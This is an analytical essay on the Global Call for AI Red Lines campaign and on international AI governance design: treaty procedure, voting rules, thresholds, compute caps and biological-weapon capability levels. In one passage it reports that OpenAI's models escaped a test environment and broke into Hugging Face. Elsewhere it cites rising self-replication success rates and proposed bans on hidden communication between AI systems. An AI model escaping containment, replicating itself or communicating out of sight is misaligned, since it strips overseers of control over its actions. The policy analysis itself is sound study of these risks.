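Most of the reported activity was meetings. Segerie's CV (2026) lists the March workshop in London, where staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies compared risk thresholds and discussed harmonising them. It also lists a workshop in Delhi with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. According to AI Safety Connect, a co-host, this took place on 18 February during a side event to India's AI summit. The agenda included a plan to propose consensus thresholds at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. By Segerie's account, the workshop there instead reached consensus on the "political bottlenecks" for red lines.

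The campaign became more specific. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a closed session in London with 76 experts. The candidate limits name acts to ban, including AI systems updating themselves in real time and hidden communication between systems. But according to the report, the thresholds for slowing or stopping development are "yet to be defined", and the limits do not represent full consensus.

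The FAQ also grew, from eight examples in autumn 2025 to ten by July 2026, with new entries on children's safety and superhuman persuasion. The entry on cyberattacks, originally a single sentence, now included three minimum cases. One of these, finding and using unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, is more exact than anything in the original call.

Nearly eight in ten French respondents supported international agreements to ban AI uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights, according to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*. That is strong support for having limits, though few people would defend AI that threatens human life. The result also doesn't show which limit respondents would put first.

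Money may have been one constraint. CeSIA sought at least $150,000, and hoped for $400,000, through *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, an online funding appeal for a "2026 diplomatic sprint". The page showed no donations nine days before the appeal closed in January 2026, but the February and March workshops went ahead.

Researchers outside the campaign had not settled the limits either. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* noted that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used for AI that helps people build biological weapons, still lacked the numbers needed to enforce them consistently.

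## The case that the calls postpone the hard choices

Most of the detailed criticism of the Global Call's wording comes from one exchange on LessWrong in autumn 2025. Oliver Habryka, who wants AI regulation, at first called the text watered down but not totally useless. After several replies back and forth with Segerie, he was "a lot less confident that it was good".

### Replacing "red lines" with "good governance"

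Habryka said he read through the campaign's website without finding a red line. To show how little he had learned, he rewrote the demand to say that governments should reach an international agreement "to govern AI well" by the end of 2026 and make sure that the governance is of high quality. If replacing a phrase with a platitude leaves the demand about the same, the phrase contributed little. Habryka allowed that even his parody conveys something, because people who sign a call about AI rather than something else imply that AI matters more.

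Segerie answered by listing what the text requires, above all an agreement between states, made up of prohibitions, with enforcement. The parody also asks for an international agreement, so the first requirement does not distinguish the call from the parody. But it makes the parody less of a platitude than Habryka thought, because a government that rejects global governance of AI would refuse both. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios took that position at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported.

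Habryka doubted that the signatories cared much about the word "international", since none of them would complain if the United States passed a strict law of its own. He is probably right about them, but other governments have more reason to care. Congress could repeal an American law without asking them, and the law would do little to restrain companies in China.

The parody does leave out the prohibitions and the enforcement. A treaty that only required licences and insurance might govern AI well without containing a red line. But asking for red lines may not rule out many treaties, because a drafter can phrase almost any duty as a ban. For example, "companies must publish their safety tests" can become "no company may release a model without publishing its safety tests".

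The campaign tries to prevent this by reserving red lines for things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". But four of the eight examples in its autumn 2025 FAQ allow the activity on a condition. They would let AI systems copy themselves with explicit human authorisation, and talk like people if they disclose that they are machines. They would also allow lethal weapons under meaningful human control, and the controlled release of agents capable of cyberattacks. These conditions are sensible, but ordinary regulation also permits activities on conditions. Habryka wrote that he had trouble thinking of any AI regulation that would not fit the form.

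### Examples without a trigger

Habryka uses "red line" more strictly than the campaign does, to mean an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action once somebody crosses it. By that standard, almost none of the FAQ's examples qualified, and he read them as a list of bad things that AI could do. People were already using AI for mass surveillance and to impersonate humans, and he thought current models arguably already helped with weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, treating the examples as red lines would require action against products now on sale, which the FAQ does not spell out.

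He then made up three red lines of his own:

- a ban on deploying AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population;
- a ban on deploying AI systems that make inaccurate statements or serve as propaganda tools;
- a ban on developing AI systems that take water from nearby communities during a shortage.

Habryka considers all three terrible. The rule on inaccuracy, for instance, would ban every language model, because they all make factual errors. Yet he could find no feature of the official examples that his invented ones lacked.

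One such feature might be severity, since the campaign's definition covers only dangers that nobody should accept. That excludes the water rule and most of the rule on inaccuracy. It does not clearly exclude the rule on jobs, because the Global Call lists mass unemployment among the dangers of AI, along with disinformation. A diplomat who proposed a ban on AI that replaces jobs could cite the Call, which twelve Nobel laureates signed.

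Habryka wrote that he saw no "Schelling threshold" for self-replication. The term, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, refers to a point that people settle on without discussion because it stands out, as two strangers who have to meet in a city might both go to the main station. Segerie admitted that red lines on AI behaviour have a problematic grey area, but argued that people can create a threshold where none exists.

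Self-replication tests by the UK's AI Security Institute illustrate Habryka's point. Segerie cited them in July 2026 in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*. The success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and there is no natural place to stop at 20% or 40%.

Segerie replies that a threshold doesn't need to fall at a natural stopping place, because a technical body can set it by convention, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. He is right that an arbitrary boundary can be useful. Voting ages and speed limits are arbitrary, so a smooth rise in capability is no argument against having a threshold.

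But somebody still has to choose the number, and a factor of ten, which Segerie treats as unimportant, makes a large difference. If 400 nuclear plants ran at exactly his example limit of one catastrophe per 10,000 years of operation, the world could expect a catastrophe about every 25 years. If the limit were one per 1,000 years, it could expect one about every two and a half years.

Nuclear and aviation regulators can also estimate the risk, partly from the failure records of pumps, valves and engines. AI is far from having such estimates. One of the "more aggressive" red lines that Segerie offered would ban systems with a "non-trivial probability of killing everyone", as judged by a panel of experts chosen by an international institution. The panel would have no past cases to count, so its answer would depend heavily on who was on it.

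The argument from convention therefore answers the claim that AI cannot have clear thresholds, but anyone who makes it concedes that the FAQ's examples lack them. Segerie came closer to what Habryka wanted when he quoted two rules from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and described them as potentially operational already. One, a rule on cyberattacks that the FAQ also cites, requires OpenAI to halt development when a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The rule has a trigger and a consequence, but OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many".

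Governments have exploited that kind of freedom before. DW's *Political 'red lines'* describes how the United States treated a "major ground operation" by Israel in Rafah as a red line. After Israeli forces entered the city, the White House said their actions did not amount to a major ground operation and so had not crossed the line. Holper, an expert quoted in the article, warns that failing to follow through on a red line can damage a government's credibility more than the violation itself. A government asked to judge its own country's leading AI company would have a similar reason to interpret the trigger narrowly.

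People who want the same limit may disagree about whether an AI system has already crossed it. One commenter on the launch post by Global Call for AI Red Lines linked to a paper whose title claims that frontier AI systems have "surpassed the self-replicating red line". Someone replied that the paper showed self-replication was possible in principle, but that current systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. Both positions are compatible with the FAQ's example.

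### Signatories who expect different things

Habryka lost confidence in the project mainly because he expected confusion and conflict once people who had signed the same text found that they had wanted "drastically different things". He was sure the organisers would reject the three red lines he had invented. He thought they were promoting a fairly narrow set of policies, and it felt "quite sneaky" to him that they didn't say which ones.

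Segerie accepted that readers could see the broad wording as "vague or even evasive". He also granted that Habryka might be right about later conflict, and that the negotiation could be painful, but pointed out that countries had managed to negotiate other treaties. He thought the FAQ resolved any doubts about what people were signing, but it can't, because it includes a note that its answers may not reflect the views of every signatory.

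Suppose an official thinks a signatory of the Global Call is equally likely to want a halt to self-improving AI or only a ban on AI in nuclear launches. People of both kinds would sign, so the signature doesn't change the official's estimate. If the call had named the halt, perhaps 80% of those who want one would have signed, and only 10% of the others. A signature would then have raised the official's estimate that the person wanted the halt from 50% to about 89%.

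Someone can sign an open call and still prefer no agreement to some of the agreements that could result. Suppose three people each want a different limit, and each would rather have no agreement than either of the other two limits. All three can sign the call, but whichever limit the negotiators choose, two of them will oppose it.

The real coalition is probably less divided than this. Most people who want to stop AI from improving itself would also accept a ban on AI in nuclear launches. Conflict is more likely when a limit would restrict a signatory's own work. For example, a cap on more powerful models would restrict Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed alongside PauseAI.

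Signing also requires little of the signatory. In an August 2026 discussion of whether Anthropic should pause some of its training, a comment on Charbel-Raphael's page dismissed a published safety standard as "cheap talk" and weak evidence of what a company would do when stopping would hurt it. A pause is stronger evidence because the company has to give something up. By the same reasoning, an official learns little about a signatory's priorities from a text that requires no sacrifice.

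People read different limits into the Global Call. Fast Company's *The time for AI self regulation is over* (2025) described narrow, operational prohibitions on the most severe risks, and explicitly not a blanket moratorium. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Segerie then wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "has always been a clear red line", and gave this as the reason the signatories had urged governments to act. The FAQ had listed unauthorised self-improvement as an example, but the signed text does not mention it. In the same post, Segerie encouraged readers who thought only a moratorium would be adequate to ask for one.

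If a call doesn't define an agreement's content, diplomats may define it in ways the organisers dislike. In the week of the launch, a representative at the UN Security Council wanted to ensure that AI never lowers the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons. Taken literally, that goal could rule out an AI tutor that teaches chemistry. Segerie replied that this was not the red line the campaign had been advocating.

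These cases show disagreement among readers, organisers and diplomats, which is weaker evidence than disagreement among signatories would be. Habryka did not name anyone who felt misled. A survey asking the signatories to rank the FAQ's examples, and to mark any they would oppose, would test his prediction directly.

### Criticism in the press

Some journalists openly mocked the launch. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reported that the details were up to governments, which it called "kinda the hard part". Its criticism was more about governments' interests than about wording. Gizmodo was unsure whether the Biden administration's commitment to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons still held. It also cited reports that parts of the American intelligence community were annoyed with AI companies for refusing to let their tools be used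 for domestic surveillance. A government that wants such tools has a reason to resist even a well-drafted ban on mass surveillance.

Another article, Creative Collaboration's *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N. Here’s what they might be* (2025), called the campaign "a very nonspecific declaration" and suggested that the lack of detail might be holding the coalition together. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI more capable than humans could bring disaster, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that such AI is coming soon. The article, apparently a surviving copy of a piece from the news site Mashable, wrongly counts Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the organisations that signed, although only some of their employees did.

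For specific limits, the article cites an earlier paper by Stuart Russell, *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*. Russell proposed that AI systems should not try to replicate themselves, break into other computer systems, give instructions for making biological weapons, or make false and harmful statements about real people. He doubts that any large language model can demonstrate compliance, a doubt also expressed in the OECD.AI post. He still supports the limits, because regulators of medicines and nuclear power do not waive their rules when compliance is difficult.

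Creative Collaboration ended by ridiculing the idea that AI companies would voluntarily shut down their models until they could prove them safe. This criticism doesn't address the Global Call, which asks governments to impose limits.

### A decade of promises

By autumn 2026, similar criticism had extended to AI safety declarations in general. VicNews' *Why a decade of AI safety promises keep failing to bite* (2026), by a former director of the digital research branch of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, opens with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six American AI companies had signed the accord a few days earlier, on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as voluntary commitments to safety practices.

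A promise can be ineffective because it doesn't specify what anyone has to do, or because it does but nobody can enforce it. The accord has the second problem. The Global Call has the first, since it demands enforcement without specifying a rule to enforce.

Before the Delhi summit's 2026 declaration came out, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was already "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries endorsing it. Common Dreams reported that he hoped for more than 80. A host who measures success by the number of endorsements has little reason to add a commitment that might lead some countries not to sign.

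In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They wanted mandatory safety testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They left the thresholds for later negotiation, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), Aguirre welcomed such calls but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

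The Paris call for AI safety and security, issued later that autumn, was more specific. Six governments and ten AI companies backed it, and the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce these commitments. If the Global Call had named its limits, it would have answered Habryka's objection, but the signatories would still have needed governments willing to enforce those limits.

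### Emptiness, evasion and delay

Critics often fail to distinguish between the charges that a call is empty, that it is evasive and that it delays action. Each charge needs different evidence, and one can be true of a call without the others being true.

Anyone can test whether a call has content by writing out several possible agreements and checking which ones would satisfy its wording. The Global Call excludes voluntary declarations but accepts bans of very different strength, so it has some content, but not much. Refusals are also evidence that a call has content, because nobody would need to refuse a call that required nothing. The American position is some evidence of this kind, although Kratsios was rejecting global governance in general and not this text in particular.

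Whether the organisers were evasive depends on what they knew and chose not to disclose. Early drafts and letters to invitees would help to settle this, especially if they showed that the organisers had described the campaign differently to different people. The public evidence is mixed. Segerie says even the core team was unsure of the wording, so there may have been no finished list to hide, and the examples were in a public FAQ.

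A commenter on the launch post asked whether the organisers had needed to avoid mentioning superintelligence to win signatories. Someone on the campaign's side replied, without answering the question, that "we have a red line on self-improvement" to cover the systems that would come before superintelligence. However, the campaign officially endorsed no specific red lines.

To prove that the call delayed the hard choices, a critic would have to show what would have happened without it. Evidence of delay would include officials citing the coming talks as a reason to put off national rules, or campaigners dropping specific bills to support the call. The organisers' stated aim was the opposite of delay, and Euronews (2025) reported that supporters hoped negotiations on binding prohibitions could start quickly. Mary Robinson signed the call and also backed a specific ban, in the Statement on Superintelligence.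 In November 2025 the organisers' agenda, *AI red lines*, still listed finding good red lines and drafting legal text as work to be done. The choices were therefore still open, but this doesn't show that the call had delayed them.

If the call did cause delay, the limits could end up weaker. David Manheim, who supports red lines only if they have force behind them, compares the current approach to a reservoir whose managers keep moving the "do not drink below this line" sign down as the water falls. The self-replication tests show how this could happen with AI. In 2023, the tests recorded a 5% success rate, so a limit of 20% would have restrained only future systems. By 2025, success rates had reached 60%, so the same limit would have applied to existing systems, and their developers would have had a strong reason to lobby for a higher one.

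## The case for fixing the procedure or a few limits first

A call can leave its limits open but specify who will set them and by what rule. Alternatively, it can name one or two limits and leave the rest to negotiators. Both options avoid the long list that Segerie thought would ruin the Global Call, and either would have given Habryka something definite to examine.

The argument for settling procedure first is that procedure strongly influences content. The choice of forum already has this effect, since each UN body has treated AI as part of its own subject. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation described this history in an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. A 2013 report to the Human Rights Council raised autonomous weapons as a threat to civilians' rights. From 2014, diplomats in Geneva discussed the same weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional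 Weapons, an arms control treaty, and in 2021 UNESCO produced ethical principles for AI.

Who attends also affects what an agreement contains. Dwan said that in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital cooperation, some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a pretext for denying them the technology. A forum that includes these countries will probably have to attach promises of access to any limit it adopts, while a meeting of the few countries that build frontier AI could leave them out.

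### One limit under three voting rules

Suppose 100 states are negotiating a draft rule that would bar companies from releasing any model that copies itself to an outside server in more than 1% of test runs. Each state will vote for the strictest limit it can accept or any weaker one, because it prefers a weak limit to none. Sixty states would accept 1%. Twenty would accept nothing stricter than 10%, and fifteen nothing stricter than 30%. The last five, which include the two with the leading developers, would accept nothing stricter than 60%.

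| Decision rule | Who can block the text | Strictest limit that can pass | States likely to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any one state | 60% | All 100 |
| Two-thirds vote | Any 34 states | 10% | The 80 that accept 10% |
| Coalition of the willing | No outsider | 1% | The 60 that accept 1% |

Under consensus, the five most reluctant states set the limit. A limit of 60% would have allowed the models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested in 2025. Negotiators might also drop the numerical limit and write that states "shall take appropriate measures against uncontrolled replication". All 100 states could accept that, since each would decide for itself what was appropriate.

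The two-thirds rule produces a real limit, but outvoted states do not have to ratify the treaty. The 10% limit would therefore apply in 80 countries but not in the two that matter most. The coalition gets the strictest text, but that text would not apply in those two countries either.

A coalition could partly close the gap through trade. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that the EU's members and countries such as India, Japan and Brazil open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. If the 60 states in the example bought enough AI services, a developer might obey the 1% limit even though its own government had rejected it. But the coalition could not inspect a model that the developer kept at home. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*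 similarly objects that closed groups of states will struggle with verification and legitimacy.

Whoever drafts the text also has power. Suppose the conference needs a two-thirds majority and votes only once, on the chair's draft. A chair from a lenient state could propose a limit of 30% and win 95 votes, although 80 states would have accepted 10%. The stricter states would vote for it because their alternative is no limit.

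The UN's talks on cyber security, which required consensus, went roughly as the example predicts. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts that a group of government experts first met in 2004 and by 2015 had produced eleven voluntary norms. The next round deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war, and the General Assembly then created two parallel groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021, and the permanent body that followed is still non-binding. The consensus rule allowed each of the great powers to stop the talks, though it did not create the disagreement between them.

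Autonomous weapons pose the same choice. Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots* (2026) reported that scores of states want a treaty against these weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel resist a binding ban. The Geneva talks require consensus, so any of the three can block a text. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, but the three could ignore the result.

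States can predict how a voting rule would affect later limits, so they will fight over the rule before they discuss any limit. A call that demanded a two-thirds vote might lose the support of the same five governments as a call that demanded a 1% limit. Settling the procedure first therefore brings the conflict over content forward, to a point where fewer words are in dispute, but doesn't avoid it.

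### Steering decisions through procedure

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast developed a general theory of fixing the procedure first in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), a study of American government agencies. Congress often passes a law with broad aims and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. The agency's officials know more than Congress does and may want something different, and legislators have little time to check or punish them. McCubbins and his co-authors argued that Congress therefore steers agencies in advance through procedure. If an agency has to announce its plans, affected groups can complain to Congress before a rule is final. Legislators can also give the groups they favour a right to take part, and can set standards of evidence that make some decisions harder to reach than others.

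American law on drugs and industrial chemicals shows how much a standard of evidence can affect regulation. A drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk. In 1991 a federal court struck down most of the agency's ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate.

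A call on AI could follow the drug rule without naming any limit, by asking that developers prove to an independent body, before release, that their models comply with whatever limits governments later adopt. The OECD.AI post by the campaign's supporters already recommends putting the burden of proof on developers, but the Global Call does not. If it had, governments would have learned a good deal about how strict the signatories wanted them to be.

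Procedure may not give the politicians who impose it this much control. In a separate article on delegation, McCubbins recounts the view of the Jeffersonians, early American politicians who wanted Congress to write specific statutes. They thought that an official with wide latitude to interpret a law was in effect making it. Woods also found some evidence against the theory, using a survey of administrators in American state governments to examine three kinds of required analysis, including cost-benefit tests. Where such requirements applied, administrators reported that elected officials had less influence on the content of rules. These are perceptions, and the association may have other causes, but a procedure may well give more power to the experts who carry it out than to the politicians who imposed it.

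The theory also assumes a principal with powers like those of Congress, which can amend the law or cut an agency's budget if the procedure fails. Treaty parties have less power because they need each other's consent to change the rules. The signatories of a public call have no formal power over the negotiators, so only procedures that governments choose to adopt can help them.

### Who decides when the text is silent

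Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. No contract covers everything that might happen, so somebody has to decide the cases it leaves out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called this power the residual right of control, and argued that owning an asset means holding this right over it.

For example, a bakery hires a van and driver for morning deliveries. It later sees a chance to deliver cakes in the evening, which the contract doesn't mention, so the van's owner decides whether the van goes out. Winning the evening customers would cost the bakery 60 in advertising and bring in 100. Once the bakery has spent the 60, the van's owner can demand a share of the 100. If they split it equally, the bakery receives 50 and loses 10. A bakery that foresees this won't advertise. If it owned the van, it would advertise and make 40.

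A gap in the contract favours the van's owner and discourages the bakery from a worthwhile investment. Hart and John Moore extended the argument to many people and assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). Whoever controls an asset that others need for their work has bargaining power over all of them.

Leaving an AI agreement's content undefined in practice favours the states and developers that already make the decisions. In international law, a state is generally free to do what no rule forbids, so each state decides what its companies may do on any matter the agreement doesn't cover. If national law doesn't cover it either, the developer decides, because it owns the model and controls access to it. For example, if a treaty banned "uncontrolled self-replication" but didn't say who would test for it, the developer would choose the test unless its government stepped in.

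The investment problem applies here too. A public institute has less reason to spend years building a test if a developer can later refuse to run it, or allow it only on terms that favour the developer. A call to give an independent institute the final say on whether a model passes would shift the residual right away from the developer, even if it left every threshold undefined.

Hart is himself among the Nobel laureates listed as signatories by Global Call for AI Red Lines.

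The comparison with contracts is imperfect. Courts protect the van owner's right to decide, but a treaty body has authority only while states accept it, and a powerful state can leave. The economists also assume that the parties can bargain and pay each other once a gap appears, but the people harmed by an AI system may live in a country that is not part of the talks. The economists attribute gaps to the difficulty of foreseeing events and describing them in a contract, but the Global Call's organisers left limits out to hold a coalition together. Better foresight would not have filled that gap.

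### Frameworks with later protocols

A framework agreement is one way to fix procedure in a treaty. The first text sets up a regular meeting of the parties and specifies how they will adopt later protocols. A state can join the framework without committing to much and decide on each protocol separately.

The argument for this design is that states may be willing to talk before they are willing to accept limits. Regular meetings bring ministers back to the subject, and shared research and reporting can narrow disagreements about the facts. A new government also inherits the membership and has to act to leave.

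But states must consent to each protocol separately, and a state that joined because the framework required nothing of it may refuse them all. Meanwhile, its ministers can cite their attendance at meetings as proof that they are acting. The ozone and climate frameworks both used this design and had very different results, so the design alone doesn't determine the outcome.

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, try to reduce this risk for AI with a hybrid convention that would be wide in scope but include specific duties from the start on issues where states already converge. Cass-Beggs and Clare, in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a framework accompanied by protocols on specific global problems that advanced AI raises. If talks stalled after the first treaty, the hybrid would leave some duties in force, whereas a framework without protocols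 would leave mainly an institution.

### Thresholds set by a technical body

Governments can also write the ban into the treaty and let a technical body choose the number, as Segerie suggests. This avoids treaty amendments, which can take years. A government may also find it easier to accept an unwelcome number from specialists than from a rival.

The default rule for amendments can decide whether a treaty is ever updated. Under the 1960 version of the main treaty on safety at sea, a technical amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. Governments adopted several packages of amendments from 1966 onwards, and none entered into force. Under the 1974 version, a government that does nothing is treated as accepting a technical amendment. The amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that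 together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage.

An AI treaty could copy this rule, but its drafters would have to decide whose objections counted. If they weighted objections by computing power, as the shipping treaty weights them by tonnage, the United States alone could probably block any threshold, which it could not do if each state had one vote.

Delegation can also become a way to delay. A ban that starts only once a committee has agreed on a threshold gives opponents a reason to ask for more research, and the committee's experts may depend on companies for their data. The drafters could prevent the delay by writing a provisional threshold into the treaty, which would apply until the committee replaced it. Those who wanted a weaker limit would then need the committee to act. But the provisional threshold would itself be controversial, so negotiators would again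 be arguing about content.

### Starting with a small core

A call could name only the limits that governments are most likely to accept, instead of fixing the procedure. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for one limit and the beginnings of a procedure. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, along with common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents.

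*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* gives a reason to start small. Negotiators who focus on specific problems of cooperation have less to bargain over and may soon be able to agree on the most feasible tasks. The article describes AI in armed conflict, particularly autonomous weapons, as ready for international rules. But the United States and Russia oppose a binding ban, which shows that agreement can be difficult even on a narrow subject.

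The legal scholar Silja Vöneky suggests the Antarctic Treaty as a model in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*. The important states agreed on a single aim, to keep the continent free of military activity and open to peaceful research, and they accept unannounced inspections of their stations. She says lawyers can turn an agreed aim or red line into fairly watertight rules, but the political will is missing. On her account, a call should at least state the aim. But Antarctica was an easier case, because few states had much to give up there and an inspector can recognise a military base more easily than a dangerous capability in a model.

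The limits with the widest support may also change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any means, so banning governments from using AI to do so would add little. Requiring companies to prevent their models from helping anyone else develop these weapons would add much more, but it would need the thresholds and tests that a short list of limits was supposed to avoid. It might still be worthwhile, because inspectors and laboratories set up for one limit could later work on others.

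### Recent proposals

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued in September that company leaders' warnings that year demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama. Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. A rule about process can be easier to check than a rule about a model's behaviour, because an auditor can see whether a company ran a required test even when experts disagree about what the result means.

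Several draft treaties use computing power as their measure, for a similar reason. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban developing AI systems above an "agreed-upon" amount of computation. It fixes the kind of limit but leaves the figure and the enforcement agency for the parties to negotiate later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that triggers strict oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the models and their developers' security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposal settles who decides but leaves the institutes to interpret "unacceptable".

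*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), specifies most of the terms. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments would monitor training runs above 10²² computing operations and ban those above 10²⁴. They would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. The rules would cover any cluster with more capacity than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen such chips, running at 40% of their nominal speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the 10²⁴ ban. A group below the cluster threshold therefore could not quickly train a prohibited model in secret.

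MIRI's draft also fixes the procedure. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, makes decisions unanimously, including whether to approve "challenge inspections" of suspected violations. Either country could therefore block an inspection the other wanted, so even the most precise of these drafts depends on continued agreement between two rivals. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) contains similar measures against superintelligence, but expects governments would in practice divide them among several treaties.

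Governments have mostly proposed institutions and left the limits for later. China proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, the first major power to do so, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reported that he also wanted "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do" and possibly a body to set technical standards. He did not specify a voting rule, and the only specific limit he insisted on was human control of nuclear weapons. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would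 help set rules and limits.

OpenAI wants the United States to lead. According to The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026), the company asks for a mechanism to develop frontier standards, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. The standards would cover AI systems that improve themselves, but the company did not propose a level at which work on these systems should stop.

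These proposals face US opposition that careful drafting won't remove. At the Security Council, Kratsios again rejected global control of AI and suggested that governments cooperate by sharing best practices. That same week, however, the United States agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, thinks such emergency measures may be the minimum common ground available. The hotline gives the two governments a procedure for the hours after an accident but leaves each free to decide what its companies may build.

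## Whether agreement survives once the limits are written down

The organisers of the Global Call have some evidence that people from different countries worry about the same things. Global Call for AI Red Lines reports in its FAQ that the campaign ran six workshops in five countries within six months, and that the same six risk domains came up at each one:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
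- loss of control over AI systems;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

The workshops brought together representatives of the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO. Campaigners, technical experts and researchers from frontier AI companies also took part. The FAQ does not list anyone from the American or Chinese government.

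According to the FAQ, the domains "surfaced independently" each time. That is doubtful, because the call and its autumn 2025 FAQ had already raised all six between them, and the participants came to meetings about red lines. The organisers are also the only source for the claim. The Future Society, the co-organiser, lists seven domains in its report on the London workshop. The report combines manipulation and children's safety into one domain and adds two others, AI control of critical infrastructure and threats to human rights and justice. The six may be the domains that every workshop had in common.

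Even if the six domains did emerge independently, governments that agree a domain matters can still want opposite rules for it. In London, some participants argued for strict bans to protect children, while others warned that broad bans could violate children's freedom of expression. Participants discussed barring any system that can shift beliefs on a scale that threatens the autonomy of "a large proportion of users", but they disagreed about what counts as "material" manipulation and how to prove that an AI system had caused it. They also noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be contentious.

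The London participants agreed more readily on procedure. The Future Society reports strong consensus that independent bodies should test models before release. Participants also broadly preferred working through existing coalitions, government purchasing rules and sector regulations to waiting for an ambitious treaty. But the organisers anonymised the discussion, so readers can't tell which governments or companies supported which limit.

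### What "facilitate" would ban

One example in the FAQ would prohibit companies from deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". Few people would object to that sentence, but it could take today's leading models off the market, depending on what "facilitate" means. A drafter would have to settle that meaning in several steps.

The drafter would first have to decide whom a model must be able to help, and with what kind of weapon, for the limit to apply. AI companies already distinguish between two levels. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic explains that a model at the CB-1 level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the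 development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Models on general sale have reached the lower level too. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra, the company's flagship, as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level that also refers to helping novices create known threats. OpenAI found that Astra had not reached its "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

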